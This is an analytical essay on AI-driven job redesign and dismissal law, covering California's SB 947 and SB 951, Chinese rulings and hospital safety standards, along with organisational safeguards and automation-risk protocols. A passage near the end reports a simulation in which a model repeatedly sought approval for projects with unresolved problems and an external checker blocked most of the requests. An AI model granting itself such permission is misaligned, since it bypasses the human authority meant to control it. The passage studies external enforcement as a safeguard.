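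In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss somebody without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one such as race. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", adds a restriction for decisions that depend on software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system for a "disciplinary or termination decision". An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

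The word "incomplete" could save the clerk's job, since the 12% leaves out her phone calls, but only if the reviewer knows about them. The Act doesn't require the reviewer to investigate much. The reviewer's evidence can include the data that produced the output, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the human must supply their own. A manager could therefore corroborate the 12% by dividing the same wage bill by the same number of referrals. A June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), would have required an independent investigation.

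An employer that relied primarily on the software to dismiss an employee must send her a written notice saying so, stating that a human corroborated the output, and telling her whom to contact. The notice doesn't have to give the reason for the dismissal. She can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used. If it used only pay and referral numbers, that description would consist of her salary.

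The Act may not cover her. It doesn't define "termination decision", and its examples of corroborating evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, suggest that legislators had individual conduct and performance in mind. If software ranked the eight clerks and the manager dismissed the one at the bottom, the Act would very likely apply. If the software only merged the roles and the manager then picked a clerk herself, the hospital could argue that no system had made a decision about anybody. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that "primarily relies" is also undefined and predicts litigation over it.

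The clerk would have to rely on the Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors to enforce the Act, because the legislature deleted a clause that would have let workers sue for damages, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Once somebody shows that an employer used such a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. That phrase leaves out terminations, perhaps by oversight, so employers could also dispute whether they bear this burden when they fire someone.

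The Act does not cover every worker. A union contract can waive it in clear terms if the contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The Act also exempts systems that employers need to meet federal requirements on aircraft development, defence or national security. It covers the University of California, which runs several large hospitals, only if the university's regents agree.

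A broader 2025 version of the bill would have come close to covering workflow redesign. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), it would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using the software. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools.

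### What layoff notices must say about AI

Newsom also signed SB 951, which changes California's layoff notice law from 1 January 2027. Employers must already warn staff and officials 60 days before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 workers. Under the new text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation replacing positions caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must also state how many layoffs this applies to, which job functions the employer will automate and what type of technology it will use.

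The outpatient clerk's dismissal does not require notice. Eighty layoffs at one large site in a month would, but two rounds of 40 in different months might not. Federal law has a higher threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) explains that a layoff of 50 to 499 full-time staff requires federal notice only if it affects at least 33% of those at the site. A site with 300 full-time staff could therefore lay off 80 of them (27%) without giving federal notice.

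The Californian wording also leaves out workers who lose their jobs to an AI-designed cut but whose work passes to colleagues. It refers to technology that replaces or automates positions, meaning technology that takes over people's work. In the outpatient office, the seven remaining clerks absorb the work. Even if an AI system designed 50 such cuts and a hospital made them all at once, the hospital could argue that its notice didn't have to mention AI.

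It is also hard to know how candid employers will be. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, told legislators that New York had received more than 160 mass termination notices since it began asking about AI in 2025. None attributed the cuts solely to AI. The legislature responded by adding "or in substantial part" to a draft that had covered only layoffs caused wholly by AI. AI may rarely be the only cause, as the group argued, but employers also have little to gain from naming it on an official form. In other settings, they may have reason to overstate its role. In a survey cited in the same committee analysis, 59% of hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

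The June draft would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. That would have given some warning of a future shortage of experienced staff. The final law only requires the state's employment department to report on the subject by January 2028, so an employer can still stop recruiting junior staff without telling the state.

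### Dismissals after automation in China

Chinese tribunals have recently ruled that replacement by AI is not a sufficient reason to dismiss a worker. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a quality supervisor surnamed Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month at a technology company. He checked the output of AI models until language models took over his tasks. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, about a year's pay.

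Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform. Such a change is usually something like a merger or relocation, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that adopting AI did not qualify. It also found that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that the lower post it offered the worker was not reasonable. In a statement quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the court added that the company had not been downsizing or in operational difficulty.

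A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar result in a case published in December 2025. The worker had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer decided to switch to automated collection in early 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel reasoned that the company had chosen the technology to stay competitive and couldn't pass the risk of that choice on to its employee.

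A Chinese hospital would therefore probably lose in court if its only reason for dismissing the clerk was a 12% saving. Neither tribunal had to understand how the software worked, because the employer's reason was inadequate even if the software did the job perfectly. This is simpler for the worker than disputing a score. But Zhou was asking for more compensation, and the company didn't have to justify giving his tasks to language models. The hospital might satisfy the court by offering the clerk a comparable post on similar pay, even if nobody made the phone calls anymore.

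### Hospital software and medical-device rules

In 2016, the US Congress excluded software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion lists appointment schedules, business analytics, admissions and laboratory workflow, so it would almost certainly cover an optimiser that merges two booking roles. The optimiser would then not be subject to medical-device rules, which could give patients some protection because they can require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale.

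EU law produces much the same result. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a patient. Under EU guidance, hospital systems for admissions, scheduling and billing are not medical devices. The program that scored mammograms in the MASAI trial was a medical device because it helped detect cancer.

The software that shortened Mr Hall's discharge is harder to classify. If it used only patients' waiting times for a nurse, it was managing staff time. If it read patients' records to decide who could safely skip the conversation with the nurse, it would look much more like a device. The cruder version may escape the rules because it uses no information about the patient's condition.

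According to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A nurse might argue that reviewing a patient's medicines involves such judgement. The outpatient clerk holds no licence, so the law would probably not cover her sense that a letter's writer is worried.

### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

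A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, and that any mistake could expose even small firms to expensive lawsuits. It also said the bill would discourage tools that might reduce bias. The unions and their allies replied that employers could keep using such systems as long as a human checked decisions to discipline or dismiss. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all the managers, let it decide without human input. Such surveys have the same weaknesses as ResumeTemplates' later survey on layoffs.

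Checking one dismissal and sending a notice should cost little compared with a year's pay. The fear of litigation is more reasonable because the Act leaves many terms undefined, though the legislature reduced that risk when it removed workers' right to sue.

Trade secrets came up less than one might expect. A draft of SB 951 would have made employers name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI system. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, advised clients to check whether their supplier contracts allowed them to disclose the name. The final law requires employers to identify only the type of technology. The case for dropping the naming requirement was weak, because a supplier's name reveals nothing about how its product works. The Court of Justice's solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* seems workable for information that really is secret, because a judge can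 examine the information without publishing it.

The Chamber's coalition wanted the legislature to wait for a review of the layoff-notice law that Newsom had ordered in May 2026. The unions called the bill a "small, but crucial first step" towards reliable data on job losses, which they said the state needed to plan its response. The final law adds no waiting time, since it only requires more information in a notice that employers already had to send 60 days ahead.

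The Silicon Valley Leadership Group made a better objection, that the draft imposed duties on AI-related layoffs that did not exist for "economically driven layoffs of the same size". The person losing the job may not care which kind it is, and managers can make unexplained cuts without any software. A duty that applies only to AI-related cuts also gives employers a reason to describe their cuts as something else. The unions would answer that the state needs to know specifically about AI. That is a fair reason to collect data on AI-related layoffs, but a less convincing one for limiting individual rights to the workers affected by them. The German and Chinese rules on dismissal avoid the problem because they apply whether a person or software proposed the cut.

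### The gap between redesign and dismissal

The table sets out what each rule requires in the clerk's case.

| Rule | Duties about the merger | Duties about the clerk's dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice that the system is in use, if it is high-risk | Explanation on request, if it is high-risk |
| GDPR | None specific to redesign | Explanation and a chance to contest, if a score effectively decided |
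| EU collective redundancies directive | None | None for a single dismissal |
| German works-council law | Information and consultation | Reasons to the council, which can object |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | None | Human corroboration and a notice, if the Act covers lost posts |
| California layoff notices | None | None below 50 layoffs |
| Chinese labour contract law | None | A valid legal ground, which AI adoption alone is not |

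The phone calls stop when the hospital merges the roles, before most of these rights begin. By the time the clerk can demand anything, her colleagues may have new duties and next year's budget may include the saving. The dispute will then be about whether the hospital treated her properly. Even if she wins compensation, or the hospital dismisses a different clerk instead, urgent letters might still go unread.

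An employer can also avoid most of the duties by waiting for staff to leave. If a clerk retires and the hospital doesn't replace her, it hasn't dismissed anyone, so nobody can demand reasons. An optimiser that cut vacant posts first would be easier on staff, but it would leave even less of a record of what the hospital had lost. The patients and family doctors who relied on the calls have no rights under the employment rules in the table.

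Extending the law to every redesign would also have drawbacks. Offices rearrange tasks all the time, and a duty to consult on each change could protect the pointless steps that Hammer complained about. A narrower rule could apply only when an employer permanently removes a post, including a vacant one. The employer would have to record what the postholder did and where each task will go, and let the people who do the work respond before the change takes effect. German courts already expect something similar when an employer defends a dismissal that follows from removing a post, but by then the employer has usually made the change.

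## Safeguards inside organisations

A hospital can record what a clerk does before cutting the job, whether or not a law requires it. It could also demand software that explains its changes, score each role for risk before automating it, or try the new arrangement for a few months before making it permanent. Researchers have proposed most of these safeguards only recently and have tested few of them.

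### Workflows that explain themselves

*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) says that a workflow that runs with little or no human intervention should be able to explain the path of a single case, the design of the workflow, the output of any AI component, and its permission to act without a person. The outpatient clerk's question is about the design, as is the paper's example of somebody asking why a process includes a credit history check. But the clerk wants to know why a step is gone, and the paper lists explaining things that did not happen among 14 open research challenges.

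The explanation should also suit whoever receives it. Customers get a plain account of the outcome, staff learn what to do next and why, managers see performance figures, analysts see the causes of delays, and auditors get a record of rules and decisions. The list doesn't include employees who want to contest losing their jobs.

Software can explain a result in several ways, such as by showing how much each input contributed or by finding a similar past case. A counterfactual, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result, might help the clerk most. It could show her that the system would have kept her post if its records had included five hours a week of calls to doctors. She would need to know this before the change took effect, and Fettke and colleagues allow for explanations in advance. But they warn that current techniques can't express a workflow's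 rules or capture enough of its context, and that people often can't make sense of the explanations produced.

Fettke and colleagues offer one illustration and no evaluation. In the illustration, an AI agent scores an invented supplier, GreenBox Logistics, at 4.05 out of 10, below the pass mark of 5. The agent's explanation says that fixing the gaps in compliance would raise the score to 6.3. That is impossible under the weights in the agent's instructions. Compliance counts for 25% and GreenBox scored 3 on it, so even a perfect 10 would add only 1.75 points, for a total of 5.80. The advice is still sound, because 5.80 is a pass. But GreenBox couldn't have found the mistake, because the explanation leaves out the weights. Fettke and colleagues don't comment on the mistake either.

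### What practitioners recommend

*Practitioner Perspectives on Agent Governance in Business Processes* (2025), by Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, makes six recommendations based on 60- to 90-minute interviews with 22 people who work on business processes and automation, mostly at multinational companies. An organisation should define its goals and count long-term costs as well as short-term ones, set legal and ethical limits, and decide when people must step in. It should also choose how much autonomy and documentation each agent needs, monitor agents and prevent them from changing in unwanted ways, and keep a way to return to the old arrangement.

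The interviewees wanted AI systems to gain autonomy gradually, starting with simple tasks. They also wanted logs detailed enough for staff to reverse a change, and fuller explanations for more complex decisions.

None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with AI agents of this kind, and only 10 knew the term "agentic AI". Much of their advice drew on older automation, in which software repeats fixed sequences of routine actions. Vu and colleagues cite a report that 30% to 50% of initial projects using such automation failed. The interviews therefore provide informed opinion about what can go wrong but no evidence that the six measures prevent it.

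### The Santander protocol

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a more exact procedure for deciding whether to automate a role. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, and say their settings are not the bank's official policy. They argue that ordinary savings calculations leave out lost know-how, a weaker ability to cope with failures, future regulation and lost trust. Under their protocol, a role goes through the checks below in order, and the first one it fails determines the outcome.

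| Check | What it measures | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Saving in cost per case | 15% or more | Preserve |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how the organisation would lose | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Resilience | Harm to its ability to cope with failures | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Regulation | Exposure to rules requiring human oversight | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| Social trust | Damage to the trust of customers and staff | Below 0.70 | Augment |
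| Composite | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" means that the organisation keeps the person, records why and reviews the decision every year. In a hybrid role, AI does the work under a person's supervision, while in an augmented role, a person makes the decisions with help from AI. If a role passes every check, the organisation automates it and reviews that decision every quarter.

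The net-benefit check compares what a task costs now with what it would cost if AI did it. This doesn't quite fit the outpatient office, where colleagues take on the clerk's work. If the hospital applied the check to its 12% saving anyway, the clerk would keep her post, but only because the saving was too small. If she cost £60,000 a year, the saving would be 15% and her post would go on to the next check.

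Each risk score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three parts. For tacit knowledge, the formula is:

Tacit-knowledge risk = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here κ is codifiability, or how fully somebody could write the job down. It is lower if the job needs expert judgement, has many exceptions or lacks documentation. IR is irreversibility, which is higher if the job takes more experience and training or if only a few people have the knowledge. CM is criticality, which depends on how much damage an error would do and how many other tasks rely on the job.

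Rodríguez Arias and colleagues calculate the score for a job that needs five years' experience and much expert judgement, and in which errors have a high impact. With κ = 0.41, IR = 0.44 and CM = 0.64, the risk is 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56, so even this job passes the check. The outpatient clerk's job would probably score no higher, so the check would not save her post.

The composite formula is:

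Composite = 0.30 × tacit knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × social trust

The composite score has a lower threshold than the separate checks so that it catches roles with several moderate risks. A role that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass each separate check, but its composite score would also be 0.65, which is high enough to make it a hybrid role.

### Invoice entry and incident triage

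Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four back-office roles, assuming a 50% saving in each. Invoice entry scores 0.00 for tacit knowledge, 0.23 for resilience, 0.07 for regulation and 0.13 for social trust. The weighted composite is 0.30 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13, or about 0.10, so the organisation automates the role. A tacit-knowledge score of 0.00 requires a job with almost no exceptions. Ford's accounts clerks spent most of their time on mismatched documents, so they would have scored higher.

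Incident triage staff decide what needs attention first when live computer systems break. This role also has a low tacit-knowledge risk, at 0.08, but its resilience risk is 0.82. Nobody could do the work by hand if the software failed, the organisation can manage without it for only an hour, and five automated systems depend on it. The protocol therefore preserves the role. An optimiser based only on cost would have calculated the same 50% saving in both cases.

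However, the resilience formula appears to contain a mistake. One of its inputs is whether the role detects new kinds of threat. Removing someone who does this should be riskier, but in the published formula a "yes" lowers the risk score by about 0.17. A role that scored 0.82 with a "no" would score 0.65 with a "yes", and would pass. The outpatient clerk's ability to spot letters that express worry would also make her seem safer to remove.

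The order of the checks also affects the outcome. A role that failed both the regulation and social trust checks would become hybrid, with AI doing the work, because the regulation check comes first. If the trust check came first, AI would only assist.

### Automation debt

An organisation might automate one step at a time, with good reason in each case, and end up with a workflow that nobody can run by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this build-up "automation debt", by analogy with the shortcuts in software that make later work harder. They measure it as a share of working time:

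ρ = time taken by automated steps ÷ time taken by all steps

The protocol gives a warning when ρ is 0.80 or more, unless regulation requires a person in at least one of the remaining steps. The protocol's example is a loan process with five steps of equal length. If the bank automates all five, ρ is 1.00 and the warning appears. If a rule requires a person to supervise the underwriting step, ρ is 0.80, but the warning doesn't appear because the exception applies.

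They reason that a legally required human gives the bank a point from which to recover. But if the bank kept the same underwriter by choice, ρ would still be 0.80 and the warning would appear. The measure also doesn't distinguish nominal approval from a real decision, so a legally required underwriter would prevent the warning even with 90 seconds per loan.

The protocol also includes a planning horizon, which projects risk scores one, three and five years ahead. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that some risks grow each year, by 0.03 for tacit knowledge and 0.05 for regulation. A role with a regulatory risk of 0.62 passes today but would reach 0.77 in year 3, so the organisation could automate it now but would have to reconsider then, when the people who used to do the job may have left. Their software doesn't make these projections yet.

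### Does the protocol replace one figure with another?

The protocol's weights and thresholds came from discussions within the lab in early 2026 and have little evidence to support them so far. The four example roles are stylised profiles, not real cases with known results. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they calibrated the composite threshold against these examples, but only invoice entry reaches the composite check, and its score of 0.10 would be compatible with almost any threshold. The researchers are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet.

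No one has measured whether two assessors would give the same answers about a role, and small differences could matter. One of the four examples, the review of software designs by senior architects, has a tacit-knowledge risk of 0.80, so the protocol preserves it. If a second assessor rated the need for expert judgement one point lower out of five, the documentation one point higher, and the impact of errors "high" instead of "critical", the score would drop to about 0.68 and the protocol would no longer preserve the role.

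A sceptical clerk could therefore say that the hospital had replaced "12% lower cost per case" with "tacit-knowledge risk 0.56". Rodríguez Arias and colleagues answer that every score can be traced to fixed formulas and recorded inputs, such as years of experience and hours of tolerable downtime, so anyone who has the inputs can recalculate it. A language model may write the justification afterwards, but it can't affect the score.

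This is an improvement, because the clerk could find and dispute an input recording that her job needed no expert judgement. She could also work out what would have changed the result. But she still couldn't learn from the score what her step was for. An assessor could record her phone calls in the form's space for stakeholders' concerns, but that space doesn't count towards any score. She could also see that codifiability has a weight of 0.4, but the only reason for that weight is that the lab agreed on it.

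Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that an institution could adjust the settings to approve cost cuts "under procedural cover". They recommend that a named person sign every change to a weight or threshold, with a date and version number, so that others can see it. That would expose a manager who raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. But a manager could get the same result more easily by giving the job a high rating for documentation, and only somebody who knew the work would notice.

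### Counting the work that remains

The protocol's first check is only as reliable as the estimate of what AI will cost. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) proposes checking such estimates by counting all the human hours a workflow needs before and after automation. The total includes time spent on difficult cases, routine checks, corrections and software maintenance, whichever department does the work.

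A few difficult cases can take up a large share of staff time. Suppose software handles 80% of cases, and the other 20% used to take twice as long as the average case. Those difficult cases took 40% of the original hours. If they now take 50% longer, perhaps because staff must first work out what the software did, they use 60% of the original hours. A manager who expected an 80% saving would get at most 40%.

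An overall saving in hours can also hide an increase for one kind of work. In another of Canale's calculations, a team handles 95 reviews of one kind each month and five of another. Automation cuts its total work from 2,400 hours to 994. But the five rare reviews now take 174 hours instead of 120, because the software for them needs 66 hours of maintenance. Canale chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't show how often this happens. Before accepting a figure for total savings, a manager should ask about the hours spent on rare reviews and on maintaining the software.

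### Simpler measures

An organisation can use several simpler safeguards, with or without a scoring system. The table shows which failure each one addresses and how good the evidence for it is.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose for each step | Nobody knows why the step exists | Indirect |
| Staged, reversible trial | A harmful cut becomes permanent | Strong in mammography, thin for office work |
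| Outcome monitoring | The harm stays hidden | Good in clinical trials, thin elsewhere |
| Named owner | Nobody acts on a warning | Expert opinion |
| Staff consultation | The data omit informal work | Indirect |
| Retained manual practice | Skills fade | Weak |
| Limits on what software may change | Steps disappear without a decision | Expert opinion and one simulation |

A purpose record can be short, but it needs to cover what the step is for, what would go wrong without it, how anyone would notice, and whom to ask. For the second payment check, the company might write that the check stops a clerk acting alone from paying a false supplier, and that the company expects a serious attempt only about once in 25 years. A manager who read this would know that three years without a recorded attempt don't show the check is unnecessary.

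No study in this field has compared organisations with and without such records. The records might have stopped the prototype by Sai and colleagues from wrongly pooling staff, and the Finnish accounting firm from dropping a function it needed. Spending an hour recording each step of a 40-step workflow would cost £1,200 at £30 an hour.

People can invent a purpose for almost anything, so the record should include how anyone would notice if the step were gone. If nobody can find a purpose for the step, the organisation shouldn't keep it forever. The insurer whose regional offices sent reports that nobody read would have saved money by stopping the reports for a month and waiting for complaints.

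### Staged and reversible trials

Canale suggests starting with shadow operation, in which the software works alongside staff without putting its decisions into effect. This can reveal wrong decisions and missing information, but not what happens when staff stop doing the work. The organisation would therefore set quality standards and rules for stopping, then hand over a limited task.

The trial should follow cases from start to finish. Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented company projects, each needing five or six reviews. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 83% of the individual reviews without a fault, but only 42% of the projects had no faulty review. Most of the faults were in how it recorded its evidence, not in its decisions. A company that tested one step at a time would still have overestimated how reliably the model handled whole projects.

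Canale has not tried the staged approach in a real organisation. MASAI, which compared two ways of reading mammograms before clinics dropped the second reader, remains the best model for testing the removal of steps or staff.

The hospital could run a smaller version for six months, with the clerk making her phone calls in alternate weeks and staying on the payroll throughout. The office would handle about 5,000 referrals under each arrangement. The hospital would probably detect a difference if 20 urgent patients waited too long with the calls and 40 without them, but probably not if the numbers were two and four. It should decide in advance how many delays would end the trial early, since the patients in the weeks without calls bear the risk.

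Keeping the clerk for those six months costs £24,000, half the annual saving, but it lets the hospital restore the old arrangement the next day with someone who still knows the work.

### Outcome monitoring and a named owner

A six-month trial will miss harm that takes longer to appear. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, call it "silent failure" when a system appears to run normally while becoming less useful. They recommend that hospitals decide in advance which results to track and how bad they must be before somebody restricts or suspends the system.

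They also want hospitals to document a chain of responsibility before using a system. The document would name who developed the system, who connected it to other systems, who tested it locally, who monitors it, who investigates incidents, who trains the users and who can switch it off. It would also show where one person's responsibility passes to another's. The outpatient office's delayed referrals turn up in other departments, so the hospital could name a senior nurse to collect reports of them, with the power to bring back the phone calls. A budget holder who has already included the saving in the budget would be a poor choice for this role.

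The minimum safeguards in the framework increase with a system's autonomy. For tools already in ordinary use, Yang and colleagues ask for testing, monitoring, a human fallback and authority to suspend their use. More autonomous systems would also need limits on what they can do alone, disclosure to patients, access to human review, and reassessment after any important change.

The framework doesn't apply to low-impact administrative automation with no plausible effect on matters such as safety or clinical decisions. A hospital might wrongly put software that merges two booking roles in this category if it doesn't know that booking staff make calls that affect how soon urgent patients see a doctor. The purpose record therefore has to be completed before the hospital decides whether the framework applies.

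Yang and colleagues based their framework on published literature and did not consult clinicians, patients or managers directly. They call it a viewpoint, not a validated tool, and acknowledge that the paperwork could burden small hospitals and take staff away from patients.

### The NHS clinical-safety standards

England's National Health Service already has a procedure for part of this. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Both require a process for finding and reducing risks to patients. The process produces a clinical safety case, which NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for release. In *Complying with NHS Digital clinical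 risk management standards*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service tells organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

In Mr Hall's hospital, a safety case for the discharge software should have listed the danger that a patient takes two blood thinners at once, and named the nurse's conversation as the protection against it. The hospital would then have had to argue that a printed sheet protected patients as well as the conversation did. Without a safety case, the nurse would have had to prove that her conversation was useful.

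However, the standards may not apply when only the human part of the work changes. Safehand, a consultancy, points out in its commentary *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 4* (2025) that DCB0160 appears to require a new assessment only when somebody modifies or updates the software. A hospital that installed scheduling software last year and now drops a nurse's conversation from the workflow hasn't changed the software. A sensible hospital would reassess anyway, and a revised standard could make this explicit.

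NHS England credits the standards with helping to protect patients but gives no figures for harm prevented. The current versions date from 2018, and health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" them. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants supported keeping the standards mandatory but said the standards lacked rules on AI and needed stronger enforcement and better monitoring after installation. Newer legislation allows future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on the revision was due to close on 11 September 2026.

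### Consulting staff and keeping in practice

The people who do the work are the best source for a purpose record, even where the law gives them no right to be consulted. They also have reasons not to be candid. A clerk who expects to lose her job may exaggerate its importance, or may keep quiet about what she knows if she thinks the hospital will use it to replace her. The hospital could reduce this problem by promising her a comparable post before it asks. It could also ask the family doctors who receive her calls, since they would notice if the calls stopped but don't depend on her salary.

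Consultation may miss tacit knowledge, because people can't always describe what they do. Watching the clerk for a day would help, as observation did in the study of nurses' double-checks.

Handling some cases manually, as Health Education England suggests, need not cost much. Booking 5% of the outpatient office's 20,000 referrals by hand, at six minutes each, would take staff 100 hours a year and cost £3,000. Given the Polish colonoscopy study, however, it is unclear whether 5% would give staff enough practice.

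A manual backup is worth much less if staff never practise using it. In the Santander protocol, answering "yes" to whether a manual backup exists lowers the resilience risk by 0.10, even if nobody has used the backup in years. An organisation could instead count the backup only if staff run the workflow by hand for one day each quarter.

### Limits on what software may change alone

The practitioners Vu and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to act alone on low-risk tasks, such as preparing data, and to leave significant changes to people. One did not want an agent to alter source systems or install new applications, because other teams manage those. A hospital could similarly let a workflow optimiser reorder a queue by itself, but require a person to decide whether to remove a step, merge two roles or leave a post vacant.

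Enforcing such limits with separate software is safer than writing them into a model's instructions. In Canale's simulation, models could ask for permission to approve a project that still had an unresolved problem, and a separate program checked each request against the rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 864 requests, and the program refused 466. The refused requests had no effect. If the model had been able to grant itself permission, some of those projects might have gone ahead without proper authority.

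A limit on single changes won't stop an agent from removing a step gradually, for example by repeatedly skipping the second payment check for urgent payments. The company could cap these skips at 1% of the year's payments, after which the check's named owner would decide what happens next. With 100,000 payments a year, the cap would be 1,000 skips.
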